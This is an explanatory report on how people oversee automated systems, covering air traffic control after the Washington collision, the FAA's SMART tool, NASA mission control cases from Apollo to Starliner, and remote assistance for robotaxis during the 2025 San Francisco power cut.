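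The priority rule adopted after Überlingen could not help, because TCAS does not issue instructions to climb or descend near the ground, partly because a descent there could itself be fatal. The jet's TCAS gave only a traffic warning, and its pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact. In simulations, a newer collision-avoidance system reduced the risk of this collision by more than 90 percent. The NTSB assumed that this system would issue climb and descend instructions at lower altitudes than TCAS does. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have sounded an alarm 48 seconds before the collision, but the sound did not reach their helmets.

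The NTSB listed the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to act on the known risk and the system's overreliance on visual separation as causes ahead of the errors of the people on duty. Some of the 50 recommendations in its final report would support human judgment, for example with time limits for supervisors and a record of why positions are combined. Others would improve the equipment, for example with conflict alerts that show how serious a conflict is and better collision avoidance in the cockpit. The most direct remedy, which required neither kind of change, was the FAA's removal of that section of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025.

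### Equipment failures and staffing

Controllers also depend on the lines that carry their radar pictures and radio calls. In 2024 the FAA moved responsibility for the airspace around Newark, New Jersey, from a facility in New York to one in Philadelphia. On April 28, 2025, the Philadelphia controllers lost radar and radio contact for up to about 90 seconds, and on May 9 their screens went dark again for about as long. No aircraft collided. Pilots could continue on their last instructions and still had TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, so every aircraft still had someone in control during these short failures. Several controllers took leave after the first outage because of the stress, and the FAA limited the number of flights at Newark.

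The weakness remained a year later. On September 21, 2026, a circuit failed at the same Philadelphia facility, according to Texas Public Radio's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). When staff tried to switch to the backup line, they found that a railroad construction crew had accidentally cut it. The FAA paused flights across the Northeast, including at Kennedy and LaGuardia airports in New York.

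The FAA has begun a $12.5 billion program to replace old equipment. FedScoop's *FAA tech teams to partner with AI vendors on customized ATC software* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had replaced nearly half its copper wiring and converted about 270 radio sites, but only 17 towers had switched from paper to electronic flight strips, which controllers use to track each flight. The agency wanted another $20 billion, and the White House had proposed $4 billion.

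The FAA also has too few controllers. In May 2026 it reported having about 11,000 certified controllers and another 4,000 in training, about 1,000 of whom had already been certified elsewhere (FAA, 2026). It set a new target of 12,563, down from 14,633 (Cooper, 2026, *FAA slashes hiring target*). This reduced the calculated shortage from about 3,600 to about 1,600 without adding any controllers. The controllers' union had helped set the old target but not the new one (AVweb, *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*).

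The rationale for the lower target is that controllers could spend more of each shift working traffic. Fox News' *FAA unveils new air traffic controller hiring plan* reports that they spend about four hours of an eight-hour shift doing so, and that the agency wants to raise this to more than five through better scheduling. The same staff would then provide about a quarter more controller time, which could reduce overtime, a total of 2.2 million hours in 2024. But controllers would also spend more time at the screen each day, and the Washington accident is a reason to check whether alertness suffers, even if they keep their breaks.

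Recruitment has improved. According to *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring* (Ryan, 2026), the FAA hired 2,235 trainees in fiscal 2026, slightly more than its goal of 2,200, though certifying a new controller can take more than two years. More than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers told the Washington Examiner that the system was at breaking point (Giaritelli, 2026, *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*). People with complaints are more likely to come forward, so their accounts do not show what most controllers think.

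### AI for traffic managers

On the day of the September 2026 outage, the FAA introduced an AI tool called SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The Boston company Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth about $875 million. SMART combines data from about 200 sources, including weather, flight paths and staffing, and predicts where traffic will build up. It then suggests changes to routes and schedules hours or days ahead.

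SMART serves traffic managers and does not keep aircraft apart. It is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. Phillip Buckendorf, the company's chief executive, says "the machine never makes a decision" (KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026)).

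Traffic planning is a sensible place to introduce such a tool because a manager usually has an hour or more to consider a suggestion, and if the manager approves a bad one, the sector alerts and the controllers can still catch the resulting congestion. But Bainbridge's objection applies here too, since nobody can recalculate by hand a plan drawn from 200 sources. A manager who has approved hundreds of good plans may also stop checking them closely, much as controllers in Washington came to expect that visual separation would work.

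The first trial covered three airports in the Washington area, including Reagan National. Don Beyer, a congressman from Northern Virginia, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs", but a conversation with the agency's head later eased some of his concerns (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The controllers' union said it had not been involved. Dave Riley, a retired controller, called the tool a step in the right direction but doubted it would do much about the staff shortage.

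At the launch, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised a slow introduction. *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (Broderick, 2026) reports that the FAA had taken the system nationwide by November 11, seven weeks after the launch. Those weeks fell in autumn, so they would not have tested the system during summer thunderstorms, when traffic managers need the most help and have the least time to question its suggestions. Data on how many suggestions managers reject, and how those flights turn out, would be better evidence of human control than the rule allowing managers to reject them.

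## Spaceflight mission control

In NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston, dozens of people look after a single spacecraft, whereas one air traffic controller may direct a dozen aircraft. Computers and astronauts operate the spacecraft from moment to moment, while the people in Houston watch its data, send it commands and advise the crew when something breaks. Controllers had this authority during both the first Moon landing and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, so the history of mission control helps show what makes human authority effective.

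### The flight director and the specialists

*Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, by Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods, draws on more than 130 hours of watching controllers during four shuttle missions and 27 simulations. The flight director led the room and was responsible for every decision about operating the shuttle. About sixteen controllers sat in the same "front room", each in charge of one area, such as electrical power or the payload. Specialists in "back rooms" supported each of them by following more detailed data. Only one controller, the CAPCOM, spoke to the crew. The CAPCOM was an astronaut and sat next to the flight director.

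On one mission, the controller for mechanical systems saw unexpectedly high pressure in a fuel pump. He told the flight director and asked to have the crew open some valves. The flight director approved, and the CAPCOM passed the request to the astronauts. The results were contradictory, and over several days controllers and engineers came up with 19 possible explanations. One was a fuel leak that would start a fire during the return to Earth. They settled on a harmless explanation, that water in the fuel line had frozen and thawed. The specialists supplied the explanations, and the flight director weighed the risk to one system against the rest of the mission.

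### Decisions made before launch

The team tries to make its hardest decisions before the flight. Controllers, engineers and astronauts spend months writing and arguing over flight rules, which set out what the team will do if a particular part fails or a measurement passes a limit. The flight director may depart from a rule if the crew's safety requires it.

The rules save time when controllers have little of it. During the launch of shuttle mission STS-76 in 1996, a back-room controller noticed that the shuttle was losing hydraulic fluid. He and his front-room colleague estimated the leak separately and agreed that it was between 0.3 and 0.6 percent a minute. Both knew that the limit for aborting the ascent was 1 percent a minute, so the front-room controller could report the leak without anyone having to debate whether to continue. Even at the higher rate, the loss would be only about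 5 percent over the climb to orbit, which took about eight and a half minutes.

Before a critical step such as a launch or a landing, the flight director polls the room, and each controller answers "go" or "no go" for their own system. The poll makes every controller commit to a judgment, and it gives anyone who is worried a moment when speaking up is expected.

Controllers also rehearse failures. Instructors feed false data into the consoles during a simulated flight, and afterward the team reviews its mistakes. Bainbridge recommended simulators for operators who rarely have to step in, and mission control uses them more thoroughly than almost any other workplace could.

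### Listening to other people's conversations

Controllers talk over voice loops, audio channels that many people can hear at once. Each controller usually listens to at least four:

- The flight director's loop carries short reports between the front-room controllers and the flight director.
- The air-to-ground loop connects the CAPCOM with the crew.
- A support loop connects a front-room controller with the back room.
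- A conference loop stays silent until a problem involves several systems.

In one simulation, the controller for mechanical systems saw her data change abruptly. She discussed the numbers with her back room, warned a colleague on a conference loop, and listened for signs of trouble from the crew and the other controllers. She learned the cause when she overheard the electrical controller tell the flight director that a power line had failed, so nobody had to think of telling her.

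Listening also gives people time to prepare. When the controller for mechanical systems announced the STS-76 leak, many other controllers switched to his support loop. He at first recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three. When the flight director soon asked each controller how this would affect his or her system, those who had been listening had already begun to work out the answer.

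Patterson and colleagues point out that sharing everyone's raw data would not have the same effect. A controller who overhears "there is a hydraulic leak" gets a conclusion that a specialist has drawn from many readings, but every listener depends on the specialist being right. The study did not compare mission control with a control room that lacked voice loops, so it explains how the loops help but does not measure how many errors they prevent.

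### The Apollo 11 alarms

On July 20, 1969, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were descending toward the Moon when their guidance computer displayed alarm 1202. Neither knew what it meant, so Armstrong asked mission control in Houston.

The alarm meant that the computer had too much to do. It ran several jobs in turn, and each needed a slot in its small memory. A radar not needed for landing kept sending the computer useless signals, which took up more than a tenth of its time. New jobs arrived before old ones finished, and the slots filled up. The software then restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs and resumed the ones that steered the craft and controlled its engine. The landing could continue unless the alarms came so often that the computer could no longer do the essential work.

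The controllers knew this from a mistake they had made in one of the last simulations before the flight. The instructors set off a similar alarm. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, called for an abort, and Gene Kranz, the flight director, ordered one. The instructors told them afterward that the computer had still been guiding the craft and that they should have landed. Kranz had the team work out which alarms required an abort, and Jack Garman, a young engineer in the back room, wrote them all out by hand with the right response to each.

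During the real landing, Garman recognized the alarm and told Bales it was safe to continue as long as the alarm did not keep recurring. Bales called "go", and Charlie Duke, the CAPCOM, told the crew less than half a minute after Armstrong first reported the alarm. More alarms followed, and Bales gave the same answer.

The case supports Shneiderman's idea of time frames. People spent days deciding what the alarms meant and seconds applying that decision, but they left the restart to software that acted in a fraction of a second. The software was essential, because half a minute without steering could have killed the crew before Bales answered. People on Earth could help during the descent because a question and its answer took less than three seconds in total to travel between the Moon and Earth. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, the answer would have arrived long after the roughly 12-minute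 descent had ended.

### Apollo 13 and improvised procedures

Rehearsal only prepares a team for failures that someone has imagined. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, and the crew had to use the lunar lander as a lifeboat. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) reports that controllers believed the main spacecraft had 18 minutes of power left. In that time the crew had to start up the lander and save the navigation data, though transferring the data normally took about 20 minutes.

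The controllers shortened the procedure while the crew was carrying it out. They could do this quickly because the procedure was already written down. The CAPCOM read the crew four lines that listed, by section number in the existing checklist, which steps to do and which to omit. The astronauts repeated the lines back and asked questions as they worked.

### The requests for pictures of Columbia

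About 82 seconds after Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam from its fuel tank hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. The foam had broken open the heat protection on the wing's leading edge. On February 1, hot gas entered the wing during the return to Earth, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

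Engineers had reason to worry. Parts of the shuttle's heat protection were so fragile that a lightly pressed thumbnail left a mark, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*. Military satellites or telescopes might have been able to photograph the wing, and three separate requests for pictures began within the first six days:

| Flight day | Who asked | What followed |
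|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bob Page, who led the analysis of launch pictures, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale | Hale contacted the Defense Department on day 7 |
| 6 | Bob White, a manager at a contractor, asked shuttle manager Lambert Austin on behalf of the engineers assessing the damage | Austin asked the Defense Department what was possible |
| 6 | Rodney Rocha, one of the leaders of the damage assessment, emailed his engineering manager | He did not get approval |

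The military had begun to look into taking the pictures when Linda Ham stopped the effort on day 7. Ham chaired the Mission Management Team, a group of senior managers who dealt with problems that went beyond the flight rules. She had asked several managers, but not the engineers assessing the damage, whether anyone had a formal requirement for the pictures. None of the managers knew of one.

Those engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. This meant showing that the damage was probably dangerous, which they needed the pictures to do. They instead used a computer model calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the one that hit the shuttle. NASA normally expected engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but here they had to prove that it was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never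 sent it because he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

On day 8 a flight controller raised the question with LeRoy Cain, the flight director who would oversee the landing. Cain checked with a senior official, heard that the managers did not want pictures, and called the question "a dead issue". The same day, another flight director emailed the crew about the foam and told them there was no concern for the return.

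Columbia had extra sensors in the damaged wing, but an onboard recorder stored their readings without transmitting them, so the consoles in mission control looked normal until the shuttle was on its way down. The engineers had been asking for the only measurement that could have shown them something was wrong.

Managers had also become used to foam falling off, because it had happened on earlier flights that landed safely. They thought of it mainly as a repair job for the ground crew. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* describe how schedule pressure led managers to accept faulty components because previous missions had succeeded. They also describe an informal chain of command that worked outside the organization's rules. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called managers and engineers overconfident and often bureaucratic. According to the summary published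 by Spaceflight Now, it considered the management of the shuttle program as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

The debate about the foam took place largely in emails, phone calls and meetings. If a specialist had reported possible wing damage on the flight director's loop, the whole room would have heard it and the flight director would have had to answer. The engineers had no equivalent channel, so each manager heard part of the argument and nobody had to respond to all of it.

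The communication delay between Earth and orbit was negligible, and the managers had more than a week to act. A study for the investigation found that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough. After shuttles resumed flying in 2005, crews inspected the heat protection on every flight with a camera on a long boom, so engineers no longer had to convince anyone that an inspection was worthwhile.

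### Starliner

NASA faced a similar choice in June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew Boeing's new Starliner capsule to the International Space Station and five of its thrusters failed during the approach. Wilmore later said that under the flight rules the capsule should have turned back, but that he was not sure he could fly it home safely. Controllers on the ground recovered four of the thrusters by restarting them, and the capsule docked. As with Apollo 11, controllers helped within minutes, but here the team also set aside a rule that was not written with this situation in mind.

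The decision about the return took all summer. Boeing's engineers thought the capsule was safe, while many at NASA thought the thrusters' behavior was still too uncertain. In August NASA decided to bring the capsule back without the astronauts, and NASA's head, Bill Nelson, cited the two lost shuttles in explaining why. The astronauts stayed until March 2025 and returned in a SpaceX capsule.

The empty Starliner landed safely, but NASA could not have known beforehand that it would, so the landing does not make the decision to return it without a crew wrong. This time NASA treated uncertainty as a reason not to trust the vehicle, rather than expecting the doubters to prove it unsafe. But NASA still had its old problems. In February 2026 it classified the flight as its most serious category of mishap, and its new administrator, Jared Isaacman, blamed leadership and decision-making as well as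 the hardware.

### Experiments with artificial delay

People on the ground can answer a question from the space station almost at once, so researchers have delayed the conversation on purpose to find out what happens when they can't. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment with three astronauts on the station and 18 people on the ground. They performed ten tasks, four of them with a 50-second delay in each direction. The delayed tasks were weekly cleaning, spacesuit maintenance, loading a cargo ship with waste, and replacing broken research equipment.

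After each task, the participants rated performance, the quality of communication and other aspects of their work. *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research* (Karasinski, Landon and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results, which appeared in a separate paper. The crew's well-being and the quality of communication were significantly worse with the delay, and participants reported stress and frustration.

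The experiment was realistic but limited. NASA chose a 50-second delay because it would not endanger the station. The delay did not apply to the station's own data, which controllers of a real distant mission would also receive late. Only the cleaning task closely matched one done without a delay, so differences between the other tasks could explain some of the result. The astronauts thought some tasks needed too little conversation to be a good test, and suggested including emergencies.

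NASA had already simulated emergencies on the ground. In 2012, Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues put crews of four in a mock spacecraft in Houston, with experienced flight controllers at eight consoles (*Autonomous Mission Operations*). The crews worked through a two-hour schedule, sometimes with equipment failures or a medical emergency. The one-way communication delay ranged from 1.2 to 300 seconds.

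With ordinary tools, the crews' average workload rating rose from 3.25 with a 50-second communication delay to 4.1 with a 300-second delay, on a ten-point scale where anything above 3 means the workload should be lower. Coordination became harder, but the crews completed only about one task fewer. Astronauts said they started new jobs while waiting for answers and then had to remember where they had stopped.

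The teams repeated the exercise with text messages, a shared display of each procedure's progress, and software that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. Coordination was easier, and the longer delay no longer increased the crew's workload. The controllers' workload still tended to rise with the delay, partly because they had more information to follow. However, every crew used the ordinary tools first and then faced the same combinations of delay and emergency with the new ones, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

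The diagnostic software also changed who was in control. One astronaut reported having already finished a procedure the software recommended by the time the ground confirmed it. The crew still decided whether to follow the recommendation, but the ground's approval came too late to affect what they did.

*Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance* (Diamond, Leon and de León, 2025) reports on controllers during a 21-day simulated mission. They completed every task when communicating in real time. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, they did not finish 12.5 percent of routine tasks and 33.3 percent of tasks involving a malfunction. They also made errors on six record forms, compared with one in real time. The study was small and exploratory, but it suggests that delay impairs controllers' performance most when something has gone wrong.

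Other results are more mixed. One of the 15 relevant studies that Karasinski and colleagues found reported that teams took longer to repair failures with a delay but may have made more incorrect repairs without one. In another, scientists directing a simulated spacewalk were more "frantic" with a five-minute one-way delay and more measured with a longer one, when they knew they had less influence. Crews who had learned rules for delayed conversation rated their exchanges with the ground as highly on days with a delay as on days without one.

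People on the ground complained that communication delay made it harder to assert themselves. Some crews ignored messages that were no longer relevant when they arrived.

### Why distance moves authority to the crew

Parisi and colleagues worked through transcripts and records of real emergencies and asked what would have happened with a longer delay. They estimated which duties the ground would have to give up:

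| Round-trip delay | What changes |
|---|---|
| Almost none, as on the space station | The ground commands the vehicle and can correct the crew at once |
| About 3 seconds, as on Apollo | The crew does the piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | The ground may be too late to stop a crew member's mistake |
| 1 to 5 minutes | The crew makes some urgent decisions alone |
| About 10 minutes or more | The crew handles the whole immediate response, and the ground plans and analyzes |

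The limits above 3 seconds are estimates, because no crewed mission has worked with such delays. But the reasoning is similar to that for the rover heading for a ditch. On Apollo 16, the CAPCOM saw loose straps on an astronaut's tool harness and warned the other astronaut before the straps caught on something. With several more seconds of delay, such a warning may come too late.

Their most demanding example is from 2013, when a pump in one of the space station's two cooling loops shut down and equipment was in danger of overheating. One controller restarted the pump while others decided what to switch off. Engineers searched manufacturing records that existed only on the ground. Fixing the problem took 12 days of continuous work by four shifts of staff, and a spacewalk to replace the pump. Most of the astronauts went on with their normal work on the first day.

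On the way to Mars, a crew of four would have to deal with about 30 alarms themselves. Two would restart the pump, one carrying out the steps and the other checking, while the remaining two decided which systems to shut down. Controllers on Earth could not safely send commands because they would not know the vehicle's current state. Only the crew would know it, so authority moves to them, even though the specialists on Earth know far more about the pump.

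NASA expects round-trip communication delays of 5 to 14 seconds for work on the lunar surface, longer than on Apollo because of extra delays in its communications network. Karasinski and colleagues found only two studies of delays this short, and some flight operations staff regard such delays as a minor concern. *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, a laboratory study, was designed to fill this gap in the research. In April 2026 Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon, but they did not land, so the flight could not test how well ground staff can supervise work on the surface. As on Apollo, the crew had no contact with Earth while the capsule was behind the Moon. They were on a path chosen in advance to bring them home.

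### How many people one spacecraft needs

According to Parisi, McTigue and colleagues in *Impact of Delayed Comm on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, the space station has more than 85 specialists available on the ground, with about 660 years of console experience between them. That is an average of nearly eight years each. A large ground team is expensive, but it lets NASA fly smaller crews in simpler and lighter vehicles.

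Automation has reduced the work more than the need for expertise. SpaceX's Dragon capsule normally docks by itself while the crew and controllers watch. NASA found in the 2000s that it could combine six specialist positions for the space station into two during quiet periods. *Space-to-Ground Communication for Columbus*, an analysis of about six months of voice traffic with the station's European laboratory, found that 36 percent of the procedures examined required talking to the ground. It also found that better instructions and onboard systems could remove almost all of this need, with unplanned situations the main exception.

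A control room could keep a small staff on duty and call in specialists when something fails. In *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson and Woods examined the risk of this arrangement by observing 16 shift changes during STS-76, which had a hydraulic leak. Incoming controllers relied heavily on what they already knew about the flight, and those who missed an update could be unprepared for what came next. A specialist called in from home would know less than an incoming controller and would arrive when the people on duty were too busy to explain.

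## Remote assistance for driverless taxis

In 2020 Shneiderman compared his proposed regional centers for thousands of cars to air traffic control centers. He expected a gradual move to such centers, starting with safety features such as automatic braking and leaving drivers less to do as these improved. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already has about 3,000 driverless cars and four centers of remote staff who support them. These staff answer questions about individual cars, whereas Shneiderman imagined staff managing the traffic.

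### Driving a car and advising it

In remote driving, a person in an office steers, brakes and accelerates while watching video from the car's cameras. The German company Vay uses it in Las Vegas to bring rental cars to customers, who then drive themselves. Delay causes the same trouble as in surgery. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 30 miles per hour travels about 13 feet in that time.

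In remote assistance, the onboard software keeps control of the car and a person supplies information or advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. If cones block part of a street, for example, a robotaxi may stop and send a request with its camera images. The assistant can confirm that the street is closed or suggest a path around the cones. The software then checks the path against its sensor data and follows it, waits, or rejects it. In one case Waymo describes in its letter to Markey, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

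In the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer suggests an action and a person approves it. Remote assistance for driverless taxis sometimes reverses these roles, so that the person suggests an action and the computer can reject it.

Seven American companies described their remote staff to Markey's office in February and March 2026:

| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | Delay each way |
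|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
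| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla's staff can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and only after everything else has failed. The speed limit makes taking over much safer than ordinary remote driving, because a car at 10 mph moves only 1.3 meters in 300 milliseconds. Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

### How many cars one person can help

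Two quantities determine how many machines one person can handle. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring one machine back to acceptable work. The number of machines is called fan-out (FO):

FO = NT/IT + 1

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, developed these measures for robots in the early 2000s. While one car drives by itself for the neglect time, the person can help NT/IT others, and the 1 in the formula stands for the first car.

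If cars drive for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, one person can handle 30/1 + 1 = 31 cars. If a disruption cuts that driving time to two minutes, one person can handle only 2/1 + 1 = 3 cars. A company with just enough staff for normal conditions would then need about ten times as many people.

Even these figures are too high, because the formula assumes that requests never overlap and that the person understands each situation immediately. Mary Cummings, who also ran the experiment on bored drone operators, worked with colleagues to extend the formula to include time lost to waiting and to poor situation awareness.

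Remote assistants have particular trouble with situation awareness because they have not been watching the car. They first have to work out where it is and what is in its way. If this adds 30 seconds to each one-minute request, the fan-out falls from 31 to 21 in normal conditions and from three to about two in the disruption. But remote assistants get constant practice, so Bainbridge's worries about boredom and fading skills apply less to them.

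How long a car waits for help depends on how the company assigns requests to assistants. Suppose one assistant handles a fixed group of cars, spends an average of one minute on each request, and is busy 80 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about four minutes. If 70 equally busy assistants share one queue, the average wait is less than a second, because somebody is nearly always free. Waymo uses a shared queue. Its assistants take a request from any car they are certified to help, then return to the pool.

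That result holds only if the cars need help independently of one another. One event can disrupt a whole fleet, just as a storm can affect every drone that a single pilot is flying.

### What Waymo's staffing shows

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for its 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The formula gives 43 only if a car drives on its own for 42 minutes for every minute of help it needs.

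But parked cars need little help. Waymo's fleet drives a little over 4 million miles a week. If the cars average 15 miles per hour, which is a guess, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 23 for each assistant. The assistants could keep up only if each moving car needed their attention less than about 4 percent of the time.

This is only a limit. Testing the formula would require the actual neglect and interaction times. Markey's office asked all seven companies how often their staff intervene, and none would say. Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says its cars resolve most requests by themselves before anyone answers.

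Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, was more open. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that its cars were receiving remote help 2 to 4 percent of the time. By the formula, one person could handle 25 to 50 cars at that rate, but Cruise told CNBC that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The difference is probably spare capacity for overlapping requests, difficult cases and breaks.

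### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the area went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gave its account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this sequence:

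| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cope without much trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
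| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car in the way of a fire crew and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | Reports of problems with driverless cars reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in about 60 cases someone had to collect it. Waymo says ordinary traffic jams caused some of the stops. SFCTA's summary of a city hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, probably mistaking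 the number of stops for the number of cars.

People trying to report stopped cars also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers, who were already taking about 40 percent more calls than usual, phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The SFMTA counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six the Saturday before, and believes it missed many because its staff were too busy to record them.

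The total amount of work seems too small for a shortage of assistants to be the explanation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had required a 30-second answer, that would have been 58 hours of work, which 70 assistants could do in 50 minutes. So the requests must have come in a sharp peak or taken much longer than 30 seconds, or too few assistants had the right certification. Poor connections may also have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out cellular networks too. Waymo has not published enough to decide between these explanations.

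Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline supports his view, since Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost six hours after the first signals failed and for nearly an hour after the requests surged. Unlike the FAA's traffic managers, Waymo's assistants dealt with one car at a time, and none was responsible for noticing that a third of the city had lost its traffic lights.

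Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed a related problem in pictures from that evening, which showed some robotaxis blocking others. He wrote for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately. Shneiderman's regional center, with its view of the whole traffic flow, would have suited this emergency better than a pool of assistants.

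Waymo has since moved in that direction. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that the cars there send fewer requests. In the formula, this lengthens the neglect time without adding staff, but it removes a human check that Waymo had introduced as a precaution. Removing it is probably right at a dead traffic light, where the correct behavior is well known. But after an earthquake, with rubble on the streets and people walking in the road, the cars might have good reason to send thousands of requests at once.

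### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled over toward the curb, as Cruise had designed it to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

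The dragging probably lasted about four seconds. To prevent it, a remote assistant would have had to receive the pictures, realize that a woman was under the car, and send a command to stay stopped, all before the car began to move. Waymo's average response time, "a matter of seconds", would have been too slow. The car could also pull over without anyone's permission.

A person with a little more time might well have understood what the software missed, because one of the side cameras showed the woman's legs. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after certain collisions, which gives people time to look. During the power cut, however, cars that waited for a person blocked the street. A designer therefore has to decide for each situation whether the car should wait or act. Waymo writes in its letter to Markey that its cars are designed to pull over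 after a collision whether or not an assistant has confirmed it. The safety of this design depends on how reliably the software detects a person under the car.

The aftermath also showed that an audit trail can help regulators only once they have seen all of it. The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, but Cruise's first accounts to the authorities left it out. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the accident, and the company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

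### What the crash figures measure

Waymo reports that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have been in the same areas. The figure for San Francisco alone is 88 percent, according to KQED. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but companies must also report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders have some way to check. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 percent fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries.

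These results are impressive. The distance driven is long enough to make a large difference in serious injuries believable, but too short for a firm conclusion about deaths, because American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles.

Waymo's good crash record is due mainly to the software on board. Waymo says that remote assistance is not meant to help avoid collisions, which the car has to do within a second or so. Assistants may still contribute indirectly, because a car that can get help is freer to stop when its software is uncertain. The crash figures don't show how large this effect is, because Waymo has not published results for cars without assistants. They also leave out harm of the kind that the power cut caused, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late.

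Assistants can also make a car less safe. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an assistant gave it incorrect information. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. It can do so when the advice conflicts with what the sensors detect, such as a cyclist in the way. But the software often sends a request because it cannot interpret a scene, and then it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

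### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistants. An industry group published voluntary guidance in 2023, and the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program against it in 2025. California has rules on training, which Zoox says it follows. Nuro reports that the state reviews its California-based assistants before adding them to the company's permits.

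California has also responded to the long phone waits. A state law passed in 2024 requires companies to have a line by July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds, KQED reports. That would have saved the dispatchers a lot of time on hold, but the person who answers still has to be able to get the car out of the way.

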